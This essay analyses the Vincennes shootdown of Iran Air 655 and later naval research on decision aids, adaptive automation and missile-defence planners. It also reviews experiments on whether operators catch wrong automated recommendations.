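Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, so the recorded code did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. Its climb was better evidence that it was one. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their captain judged it harmless, though his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

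### Why the crew misread the aircraft

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the coordinator, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The crew had reason to expect an attack because they were in their first battle, intelligence had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July holiday, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners.

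Radio challenges to aircraft were a poor guide to the air traffic. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in Oman. The medical team also arrived after the hearings had closed, and stress could be used to explain almost any mistake made in battle.

The investigators raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. His account fits this fairly well. He reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would see if they read the range in nautical miles as an altitude in thousands of feet. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 nautical miles away.

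This does not explain why others remembered 7,800 feet. The investigators matched one person's memory to the falling wreckage, which passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

The reported speed may have come from another aircraft. Vincennes first shared the airliner's track as number 4474, and the number later changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, number 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up its track for five seconds. Anyone else who used the old number could have seen a speed close to the 445 knots that the crew reported. The investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks by the data link. A person could still have confused the two tracks, but there is no proof that anyone did.

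The displays made such mistakes hard to catch. Four screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his senior officers the position and speed of every track, but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, so an operator had to remember the previous number to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. He also recommended IFF equipment whose listening range would follow the selected track.

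Poor displays explain the false IFF reply better than they explain the false descent. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a readout in front of him that would have shown at a glance that the aircraft was climbing. He told the investigators that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

Rogers had weakened the checks by the way he reassigned his officers. For operations in the Gulf, he had moved his best air-defence officer into a seat beside him to advise on the air battle for the whole force. That officer also had to report by radio to the task force commander. A less experienced officer, who had not completed the qualification for the job, took over the ship's own air defence. The petty officer thought the replacement weak and began to take the lead himself, and nobody senior was then checking his reports against the data.

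A misread number and the lack of an independent check together probably explain the false descent best, with stress making both more likely. 

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they had not changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also said that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's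 data.

Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The US military ran the inquiry itself and had no access to the airliner's flight recorders or wreckage.

### Rules set before the attack

If Crowe was right, part of the decision was made before the flight. Following an existing instruction, an operator had marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The crew had also drawn the airliner's route on a large screen as a single line, although the real corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The aircraft was only about 3 nautical miles from the centre, but Rogers counted that distance as a sign of hostility.

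Aegis crews can enter rules, which they call doctrine, into the computer in advance. Each rule pairs conditions with a response. To take an invented example, a crew might tell the system to treat as hostile any track that approaches from a certain direction, below 1,000 feet and faster than 500 knots, without a friendly IFF reply. The response could be to alert an operator, prepare an engagement or fire.

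The mode then determines how much the computer does. In manual mode, operators start each engagement themselves. Semi-automatic mode is a form of approval mode, in which the computer prepares the engagement, and automatic mode is a form of veto mode. A ship can use different settings for different weapons. On 3 July, one of Vincennes's close-range defensive guns was in an automatic anti-aircraft setting, but a "hold fire" order kept it from shooting.

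The crew fired the missiles manually. The ship's air-defence officer gave the order, the missile supervisor asked for confirmation and pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned a key. All three relied on the same false identification, so the extra steps were not an independent check.

The invented rule above would not have matched the airliner, which was too high and too slow. A broader rule covering any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have matched it, even with perfect data. The crew write such rules in advance, when they have hours to consult maps and airline schedules but can't know that a flight will leave late or that a gun battle will be under way. When they set the conditions, they therefore make much of the choice between shooting at an airliner and letting a missile through. The actual rules are secret, and the US Department of Defense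 removed the section on Vincennes's doctrine from the public version of its investigation.

### How officers judge a track

After the shootdown, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), a paper by the programme's researchers, also describes the opposite mistake, made in 1987, when the captain of USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and its attack killed members of his crew.

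The researchers drew on a study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, who identified 183 decisions by senior officers in Aegis operations rooms during 14 real incidents. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was happening. Officers made about 87% of those judgements by feature matching, comparing what they saw with situations they already knew. For the rest, they built a story to explain facts that did not fit together.

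The other 80 decisions were about what to do. Officers intended 20 of these as a final course of action and made the rest to get more information, a better position or better use of their resources. They compared several options in only 5% of cases and otherwise chose a response they recognised as suitable.

These figures describe how officers decide but don't measure how good their decisions are. The crew of Vincennes wrongly matched a military code, a military airfield and a direct approach to a familiar pattern. The findings also suggest a difficulty for automated planners like the Royal Navy's, because their best plan may look unlike anything an officer has seen.

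About twelve kinds of information can help identify an aircraft, and two or three are rarely enough. For example, officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many fly in between, as Iran Air 655 did.

Hutchins and colleagues then measured how officers performed with a simulation of existing displays. They tested six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, while other Navy personnel played the supporting team. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts in each. The researchers counted an average of 14 serious errors (range 9 to 22), and the officers took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

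"Serious error" was a broad category that included warnings to aircraft still in their own country's airspace. The researchers counted two engagements as wrongful because the officers had skipped steps before firing, not necessarily because the targets were harmless. The scenarios were deliberately crowded and ambiguous, so the error rate is a poor guide to routine operations at sea. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending.

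### A display of evidence for and against

The programme's prototype display was meant to reduce some of this load on memory. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a screen that plotted each track's altitude against its range, kept its earlier positions visible and used an arrow to show whether the track was climbing or descending. Another part of the screen listed the actions that the ship's orders required, when to take them and which ones the crew had already taken.

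A panel called "basis for assessment" was meant to counter officers' tendency to see what they expected. An officer could select "threat", "non-threat" or "unknown" for a track and see the evidence for and against that assessment, along with the assumptions it required. The table below illustrates what such a panel might have shown if an officer had selected "threat" for Iran Air 655.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumptions |
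|---|---|---|
| Heading straight for the ship | Climbing steadily | It carries a weapon that can hit a ship |
| Took off from an airfield with fighters | Inside a civil air corridor | Its pilot heard the warnings |
| No reply to warnings | No fighter radar detected | Its radar is switched off |

The assumptions column may be the most useful. The investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to be listening to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. An officer who saw "its pilot heard the warnings" listed as an assumption might have given less weight to the airliner's lack of reply. The officer still had to decide how much each item mattered, and the panel could not correct a wrong track in the underlying picture.

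The designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so the display mostly rearranged data the ship already had. Eight experienced teams tested an early version in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with their usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either setup. Observers checked once a minute what the commanding officers and tactical action officers were looking at, and found them using the prototype 66% of the time.

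With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and needed significantly fewer messages to clarify what was happening. Every team worked both with and without the prototype, so differences in skill between teams can't easily explain these results. But the researchers could not separate the effects of the individual panels, so they could not tell whether listing evidence for and against a threat helped.

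More defensive action would have helped the crew of Stark, but preventing another Vincennes requires fewer attacks on harmless aircraft. The experiment was too small to show whether the prototype reduced such attacks. The earlier tests produced two wrongful engagements in 24 runs. At that rate, the 16 runs without the prototype would produce only one or two, so the improvement would be unclear even if the prototype eliminated such engagements.

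### The Multimodal Watchstation

By the late 1990s, the Navy also wanted smaller crews. It planned to run a new destroyer, the DD-21, with 95 people instead of 350. *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations* (Osga, 2003) describes the Multimodal Watchstation, a console built to help make this possible. It had three touchscreens, and its software took over more of the work than the TADMUS display did.

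In the full version, the software identified tasks, such as reporting a new track or warning an aircraft, and displayed them as icons in a queue. When an operator chose one, the software gathered the relevant information and drafted the order, message or report, which the operator then reviewed and sent. Osga describes this as a change from preparing the work by hand to supervising and reviewing it.

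Osga's team compared eight nine-person Aegis crews using their normal equipment with eight five-person teams using the new consoles. Six of the smaller teams used a basic version of the console, and only two used the full version. Both groups handled the same simulated air-defence scenario, in which role-players acted as aircraft and other ships. One track, number 132, gradually showed signs of hostile intent and then attacked.

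| | Aegis crews | Basic watchstation | Full watchstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the track's changes in movement | 1 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Questioned or warned it | 2 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Engaged its missile after the attack | 7 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Nearly every team eventually engaged the missile, but most Aegis crews did so at the last moment. The watchstation teams also varied less in how quickly they reported new tracks, and the two teams with the full version missed only one report between them. Expert observers did not find the smaller teams overloaded.

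Osga calculated that a statistical comparison of the reporting results would need more than 20 teams. The difference in noticing track 132 is larger. If the equipment made no difference, a split as uneven as one of eight teams against all eight would occur about once in 700 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the console is not the only other one. Osga reported this track as one of a few critical events, the two groups took the test about a year apart, and the observers who rated workload knew which equipment each team had.

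The basic version, which lacked the task queue and the prepared drafts, also did as well on track 132 as the full one. Better displays and simpler procedures therefore seem a more likely cause of that improvement than the drafting software. These results also do not show how well operators reviewed the drafts. Measuring that would require giving operators some drafts with mistakes and counting how many of those they sent.

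Obermayer and Nugent, who worked on the console's alerts, wrote that its designs and software were intended for future Navy warships. The DD-21 programme eventually led to three Zumwalt-class destroyers. The Navy's other destroyers and remaining cruisers still use Aegis, with newer computers and displays than Vincennes had. USS Gettysburg, whose crew shot down a US fighter in 2024, is one of those cruisers.

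## Dutch, German and Canadian prototypes for sharing work between operator and system

In the Multimodal Watchstation, the software always drafted and the operator always reviewed. In the 2000s, researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, designed a combat management system in which the division of work changes with the operator's workload. German researchers worked on the settings that control a semi-automated system, and a Canadian team built a planner that presents a finished defence against several missiles, so the operator checks something different in each design.

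In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) were concerned that a small crew might have too much to do in intense periods, and might lose touch with the situation in quiet ones and be unready to step in. They proposed adaptive automation, in which the computer takes on more work when the operator is overloaded and hands it back when things calm down.

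### A separate setting for each track and task

The Dutch design sets the level of automation for each task on each track. The computer might identify one aircraft while an officer identifies another and decides whether to engage either of them. De Greef and Arciszewski report in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that naval users found this division easy to understand, whereas dividing the work by task alone had proved difficult.

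The officer and the computer assess the same tracks at the same time, and the system stores their conclusions separately. For example, the officer may mark an aircraft as neutral while the computer marks it as suspect. The four levels of automation differ in what the computer does with its assessment.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its assessment if the operator asks |
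| CONSENT | Alerts the operator when the two assessments differ |
| VETO | Acts on its own assessment and alerts the operator, who can intervene |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely |

In CONSENT, the operator still does the task and the computer only points out disagreements, so despite its name it is not approval mode. This helps most with old judgements. An officer who identified an aircraft ten minutes ago may not notice that it has since left its air lane, but the computer keeps reassessing the aircraft.

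The comparison covers only what people enter into the system. It would not have caught the false reports aboard USS Vincennes that the aircraft was descending, because the petty officer spoke them aloud.

The crew also make working agreements with the system in advance. These set the lowest and highest levels of automation the computer may use, so that it does not take over a responsibility the crew meant to keep. Within those limits, the level can change during an operation.

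### A friendly helicopter and an ambiguous aircraft

Suppose a frigate is tracking two aircraft among many others. One is an allied ship's helicopter, which answers the IFF query and follows its planned route. The other is a light aircraft that does not reply, is outside any air lane and is heading roughly towards the frigate. The crew might have the following working agreements, which are invented here for illustration.

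| Task | Clearly friendly track | Ambiguous track |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying it | ADVICE to SYSTEM | CONSENT only |
| Monitoring its behaviour | CONSENT to SYSTEM | CONSENT to VETO |
| Engaging it | ADVICE only | ADVICE only |

At first the officer has time to identify both. The officer marks the helicopter as friendly, the computer does the same, and no alert appears. The officer marks the light aircraft as unknown, but the computer marks it as suspect because of its course. The system reports the difference, and the officer asks the coastguard whether anyone recognises the aircraft.

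When more tracks appear and the officer falls behind, the system moves the helicopter to VETO or SYSTEM and takes over identifying and monitoring it. The system can also take over monitoring the light aircraft, provided it alerts the officer to what it does, but the officer must still identify that aircraft.

The tracks that are safest to hand over to the system also need the least effort. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) expected friendly and neutral tracks to need only routine processing, and unknown and suspect ones to need careful reasoning. Handing over one helicopter track therefore saves the officer little work, though handing over twenty routine tracks might save a lot.

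The Dutch design also has a safety net in case the light aircraft comes close without being identified. The crew should have identified every track by the time it reaches the "identification safety range". If an unidentified track crosses that range, the system activates the safety net for it, even if the officer is not overloaded and has just been looking elsewhere. Under the agreements in this example, the system could only warn the officer. A crew expecting missiles might agree to a stronger safety net, such as automatic engagement of any hostile missile that nobody has engaged by a set distance.

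The agreements also rely on correct identification. If the computer wrongly marks the light aircraft as friendly and the officer accepts this, the aircraft moves into the group that the computer may handle alone. The officer then has less reason to look at it again.

### Deciding when an officer needs help

The system has to estimate how busy an officer is without interrupting to ask. The Dutch team first tried timing officers' responses to alerts. One officer averaged 32.9 seconds over three practice scenarios, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so the system would offer that officer help whenever a response took longer than 35.9 seconds.

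De Greef and Arciszewski checked this rule against recordings from an earlier workstation evaluation. In one scenario, the officer received 21 alerts. Seven responses were slow enough to trigger help, twelve were faster than the normal band, and only two fell within it. The band was narrow because it was based on the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average, not how much individual responses vary. The standard error also shrinks as data accumulate, so with more data on an officer, the system would treat more ordinary delays as signs of overload.

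The alerts were also unevenly spaced. More than seven minutes passed without one, and then five came within eight seconds near the end. During the long gap, the system had no response times from which to estimate the officer's load. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that they needed other information, and suggested projecting the tracks' movements to predict how many would soon enter the officer's sector.

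The later design combined response times, the number of disagreements between the officer and the computer, and an estimate of the situation's demands based on the number of tracks and how many were unknown, suspect or hostile.

To test that estimate, the team gave 18 university students a simplified version of the job. The scenarios contained 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. Because the total number of tracks and the number of hostile ones increased together, the experiment could not show how much each contributed to the workload.

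### The trial with Dutch naval personnel

The team then compared adaptive and fixed versions of the system with four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. Each participant worked alone at a four-touchscreen console connected to a simulated ship. They had to identify the surrounding tracks, defend the ship, steer it and direct a helicopter. An experimenter answered their messages and played the rest of the crew.

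The participants spent the first day learning the system and practising on three scenarios. On the second day they worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes each, all intended to be demanding. The team had written four scenarios with naval experts. Two involved fairly traditional air and surface warfare, and two involved smuggling and a possible terrorist attack.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, published in 2010, reports that adaptive automation raised efficiency by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios. It found no negative side effects. However, participants' ratings of workload and trust did not differ between the adaptive and fixed versions.

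The runs with the fixed version suggest why workload ratings may have missed a real benefit. In the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks, participants responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting, but they did not rate these scenarios as harder. De Greef and Arciszewski thought the participants had kept their effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk from everything outside it. One participant said his rating should have been at the maximum much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

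This also makes the 60% gain harder to interpret. If an operator has been ignoring distant tracks, a computer that handles them does useful work without making the operator feel less busy. But tracks can be handled faster and in greater numbers and still be identified wrongly. The team's measures included the number of tracks handled and the time taken to respond to alerts, and neither would show whether an officer noticed when the computer misidentified a track.

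The trial also showed that a backlog of alerts is not always a sign of overload. Warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. They had learned in training to concentrate on the difficult cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant, but they had no assistant in the trial. A system that treated every backlog as overload would offer help to officers who were setting priorities sensibly.

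### Who is in control?

If automation can shift during an operation, people may become unsure which tasks they are still responsible for. Setting automation separately for each track makes this a serious objection. The busiest student scenario had 34 tracks, and the Dutch design lists six tasks for each one, from combining its sensor readings to engaging it. Any of the resulting 204 combinations of track and task could shift between operator and system.

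Arciszewski and colleagues relied on working agreements to address this. Because the crew choose the limits, they can know beforehand which tasks the computer will never take over. An officer who has reserved every engagement decision doesn't need to wonder whether the computer is about to make one. The agreements help less when they allow a wide range of levels. An officer who allowed anything from ADVICE to SYSTEM for friendly tracks still has to find out which level applies now.

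The trial is only weakly reassuring. If one operator in ten became seriously confused about who was in control, a group of eight would have a 43% chance of including none. The participants also worked alone, so the trial could not show what happens when one person hands over a task and a colleague assumes the first is still doing it.

A later TNO team returned to the problem while designing controls for uncrewed naval vessels. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) lists "mode confusion" among the disadvantages of mixing levels of automation. The team first showed two naval experts separate interfaces. In one, the human selected the tasks, and in the other, the computer carried them out under broader goals. The experts preferred different interfaces in different situations, so the team combined the two interfaces and showed the result to two more experts.

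In the combined design, the crew choose before the mission how the system will carry out each kind of action, and the screen shows which mode applies. They can also lock a critical action to "human-approved" execution. This lock is a stricter version of a working agreement, because the level of automation cannot change once the mission has begun.

But the name of the "human-approved" mode could confuse operators. Van Tuijn and colleagues define it as a mode in which the system acts after the human approves or a visible countdown ends. The system therefore acts even if no one responds, which is veto mode. An officer who took the name literally might leave a doubtful proposal unanswered, believing this would stop it. The design is still a concept, and interviews with four experts cannot show how often people would make that mistake under pressure.

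### Checking the settings in advance

FGAN, a German defence research organisation that later became part of the Fraunhofer Society, worked on displays for anti-air warfare and on helping operators set the parameters of a semi-automated combat system. These are values, such as distances and speeds, that determine when the system responds. They matter, like the doctrine rules on Aegis ships, because the crew set them before knowing exactly what will arrive.

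The Dutch identification safety range shows why an operator might need help. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s takes 80 seconds to reach the ship from 20 km away and 160 seconds from 40 km, so extending the range from 20 km to 40 km gives the crew 80 more seconds. It also quadruples the area inside the range, so if air traffic is evenly spread, the crew have about four times as many aircraft to identify.

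On a settings page, an operator would see only a number change from 20 to 40, and would notice the extra warning time and work later. A useful aid would show both effects before the operator accepted the change, perhaps by applying the new setting to a recording of the previous day's traffic.

An operator may have hours to check a setting, but the system applies it to every track that meets its conditions, including tracks that nobody anticipated. Unlike a misjudgement about one aircraft, a poor setting may therefore cause the same mistake all day.

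### A Canadian planner for missile defence

Canada's INCOMMANDS project concentrated on the later steps, from ranking threats to planning the response. It aimed to develop, demonstrate and evaluate decision aids for the command teams of Halifax-class frigates (McFadden, 2011, *INCOMMANDS TDP*). Its planner, CORALS, handles attacks by several anti-ship missiles at once.

Benaskeur, Irandoust and colleagues (2011) explain in *Decision Support Tool for Anti-Ship Missile Defence Operations* that experienced operators need decision support because, although they deal well with threats that arrive one after another, their decisions tend to get worse when many arrive together.

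The process starts by ranking threats by their intent, capability and opportunity to do damage. The software then rules out responses that the ship cannot or may not use, for example because the rules of engagement forbid them, a weapon cannot point at the threat or its ammunition has run out. CORALS receives the resulting targets, wind data, and the state of the ship and its weapons.

The frigate can fire interceptor missiles, its main gun or a close-range gun, or it can try to mislead the incoming missile with a jammer or with chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material. CORALS first plans for each target separately and schedules each action for when it is most likely to succeed. It then combines the plans and resolves any conflicts between them by moving or removing actions. CORALS therefore deals with timing and conflicts as well as the basic problem of matching weapons to threats.

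In an invented example of how a conflict changes a plan, two missiles, A and B, approach a frigate. An interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping either missile, and the gun has a 50% chance. Using both against one missile gives an 85% chance of stopping it, so the two separate plans would have about a 72% chance of stopping both missiles. But the plans conflict because they require the gun to fire in two directions at once.

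| Way to resolve the conflict | Chance of stopping A | Chance of stopping B | Chance of stopping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire the gun at B later, when its chance is 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 67% |
| Do not fire the gun at B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 60% |

In the best plan, the gun fires at B at what looks like a bad time. An officer who saw only B's part of the plan might move the shot earlier and recreate the conflict. To judge the timing, the officer needs to know that the gun is busy with A.

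The Canadian displays could help with this. Operators had a map of the tracks and separate displays for threat evaluation and for the response, both with explanation functions. The plan display showed the actions against each target over time, with a different colour for each weapon. An officer could therefore see the gun's two tasks together, which the map would not show.

The operator also chose whether the planner should maximise the ship's chance of survival or minimise the expected remaining threat. The second option is the standard weapon-assignment objective, with each target's threat level as its value. The two options can favour different plans even against two equally dangerous missiles.

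| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that missile A gets through | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Chance that missile B gets through | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average number that get through | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Chance of stopping both | 38% | 42% |
| Chance of stopping at least one | 97% | 88% |

In this invented case, plan X leaves the smaller expected threat. Plan Y gives the ship a better chance of survival if one hit would sink it, but plan X is much better if sinking it would take two. CORALS did not allow for partial damage when Benaskeur and colleagues described it, so a captain who cared about that difference would have had to weigh it separately.

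The operator could also limit the planning time. CORALS produces successively better plans and returns the best one it has when time runs out. An officer should know whether it finished searching, because a short limit may explain why a plan seems poor.

At that stage, the team was still investigating how to let an operator add steps or constraints to the plan. An operator who disliked one action could then change the plan instead of having to accept or reject all of it. The operator could also introduce mistakes, so the software would have to show how each change affected the rest of the plan.

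A related Canadian project, ATAC, focused on the earlier step of threat evaluation. After a study found limitations in the systems on Canada's frigates and destroyers, Defence R&D Canada set out to make the automation transparent and let users control and reconfigure it.

The project's laboratory could simulate attacks and record how operators responded, but the published account of CORALS covers the planner more than its users. Benaskeur and colleagues report that the planner worked efficiently in experiments and had features that other planners lacked. They give no figures for how quickly frigate operators understood its plans or how often they rejected a bad one. The explanation displays are therefore a reasonable design, but there is no evidence that they improved checking.

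### What each check can catch

| Design | What the human checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | The identity of a track | As the track approaches |
| German | The settings of the system | Mostly before an attack |
| Canadian | The finished engagement plan | Shortly before firing |

If a crew wrongly marked an airliner as hostile, the Canadian plan display would do little to reveal the mistake, because CORALS takes the list of targets as given. Its plan could be free of conflicts, well timed and very likely to succeed, so nothing about the plan's quality would prompt an officer to question the target.

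Well-chosen settings could stop the mistake from going further, for example by barring automatic engagement of anything climbing inside an air lane. They would work only if someone had anticipated the case, and would not protect an airliner that had strayed outside its lane.

The Dutch comparison addresses the error most directly, since an alert appears if the computer classifies the aircraft as neutral. But the officer and the computer often use the same sensors. If both rely on a false IFF reply like the one on Vincennes, they may assign the same wrong identity, and no alert will appear.

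## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong recommendation

The published accounts of the Dutch and Canadian prototypes give no figures for how often operators caught a wrong recommendation. Other researchers have measured this by giving people aids that sometimes make mistakes, mostly in simpler tasks than defending a ship.

People can accept wrong advice, often out of automation bias, or reject sound advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than one's own judgement. On a warship, accepting a wrong plan might mean firing at an airliner, and rejecting a sound one might mean letting a missile through. An experiment has to measure both errors to show whether a human check helps, because an operator who rejected every plan would catch all the wrong ones.

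### Reliable aids and their failures

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman gave 18 people a task similar to weapon assignment. With help from an automated aid, participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some versions of the aid recommended pairings, while another only displayed the information needed to choose one. The aid was right 80% of the time in some sessions and 60% in others.

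When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. Wrong recommendations hurt performance more when the aid was usually right, probably because people checked it less after seeing it succeed more often. At 80% reliability, people also handled failures better if the aid had only supplied information than if it had recommended a pairing.

A more reliable aid can do less damage overall even if each of its failures does more. Suppose people catch half the errors of an aid that is wrong 20% of the time, but only 30% of the errors of an aid that is wrong 5% of the time. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Rovira and colleagues found. In every 100 recommendations, people would miss 10 errors from the less reliable aid and 3.5 from the more reliable one. The more reliable aid is still the better choice, but a navy that tested its operators on an early, error-prone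 version of a planner would overestimate how well they would check the finished one.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An engagement planner chooses actions, whereas the TADMUS display set out evidence for and against a threat and left the choice to the officer.

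### Too much trust and too little

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task loosely modelled on a naval radar display. Each of 126 people recruited online steered a simulated ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. Participants had to change course, watch which ship responded, and identify the hostile ship and its behaviour. About a quarter of each ship's moves were random, so a single response was weak evidence of hostility.

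In earlier studies, people working without help got about half of the trials right. In this study, an aid that was right 87% of the time began highlighting the most suspicious ship after five moves. With its help, participants got 75% of trials right and needed about 16 moves instead of 20.

The participants did worse than the aid alone. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because they had to name the behaviour as well as the ship. They chose the right ship on about 81% of trials, but would have reached 87% by always accepting the aid's choice.

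Participants agreed with the aid in 71% of the trials where it highlighted the wrong ship and in 87% of all trials. So in every 100 trials, they overruled about 4 of the aid's 13 wrong choices and about 9 of its 87 correct ones.

The same people therefore trusted the aid too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. They lacked a good way to tell its mistakes from its correct choices, so telling them to trust it less would have led them to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also to reject more correct ones.

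For the last two trials, Patton and colleagues took the aid away, and participants did worse than they had before they used it. They had worked with the aid for only sixteen trials, which is a short time in which to lose a skill. Patton and colleagues think that keeping track of the ships took so much memory that participants had none left for learning the task, even with the aid. Participants may also have tried less hard at the end.

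### Cadets, civilians and soldiers

People with military training might check advice better than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft, partly hidden from view, belonged to their own side or the enemy. They judged by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail.

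After giving an answer, the participant usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, so it was wrong about half the time. Their main comparison used the five easier rounds of the ten, in which all three features were visible enough for participants to check the recommendation.

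| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly. The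 civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected sound advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis, which they describe as covering cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. If 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, they would produce about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the cadets' 44% rejection rate greatly overstates their distrust. The figures for wrong advice do not have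 this problem, because a participant could switch to a wrong answer only if the AI had disagreed.

Kahn and colleagues also cite USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer. According to the official investigation, however, the crew misreported or overlooked data that the computers had recorded correctly, rather than considering and rejecting a computer's identification.

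*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports clearer signs of distrust. The researchers built a close replica of an AI aid that recommends targets for military strikes. According to the paper's abstract, which the security specialist Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. They considered simulated strikes recommended by either the aid or human intelligence officers.

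Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias, which legal scholars have often assumed in debates about such aids. Shereshevsky points out that this is a single study with clear limitations.

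This comparison is a good test of whether people favour a computer over a human source, but a weaker test of whether they catch mistakes. In a hypothetical case where people approve 90% of the strikes that human officers recommend and 80% of those that a computer recommends, they are averse to the computer by this measure, but they may still be approving most of its bad recommendations. To find out, researchers would have to include strikes that participants ought to refuse and count how many they refused.

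The source of the advice mattered much less to the West Point cadets. They changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst, a difference that chance could easily explain. One possible reason is that the cadets only had to identify an aircraft, while the Israeli participants had to decide whether to launch an attack that might kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for equal harm caused by action. If the same applies to blaming oneself, refusing a strike feels safer than approving one. An officer defending a ship has less reason to feel this way, because refusing to fire at a real missile may kill the crew.

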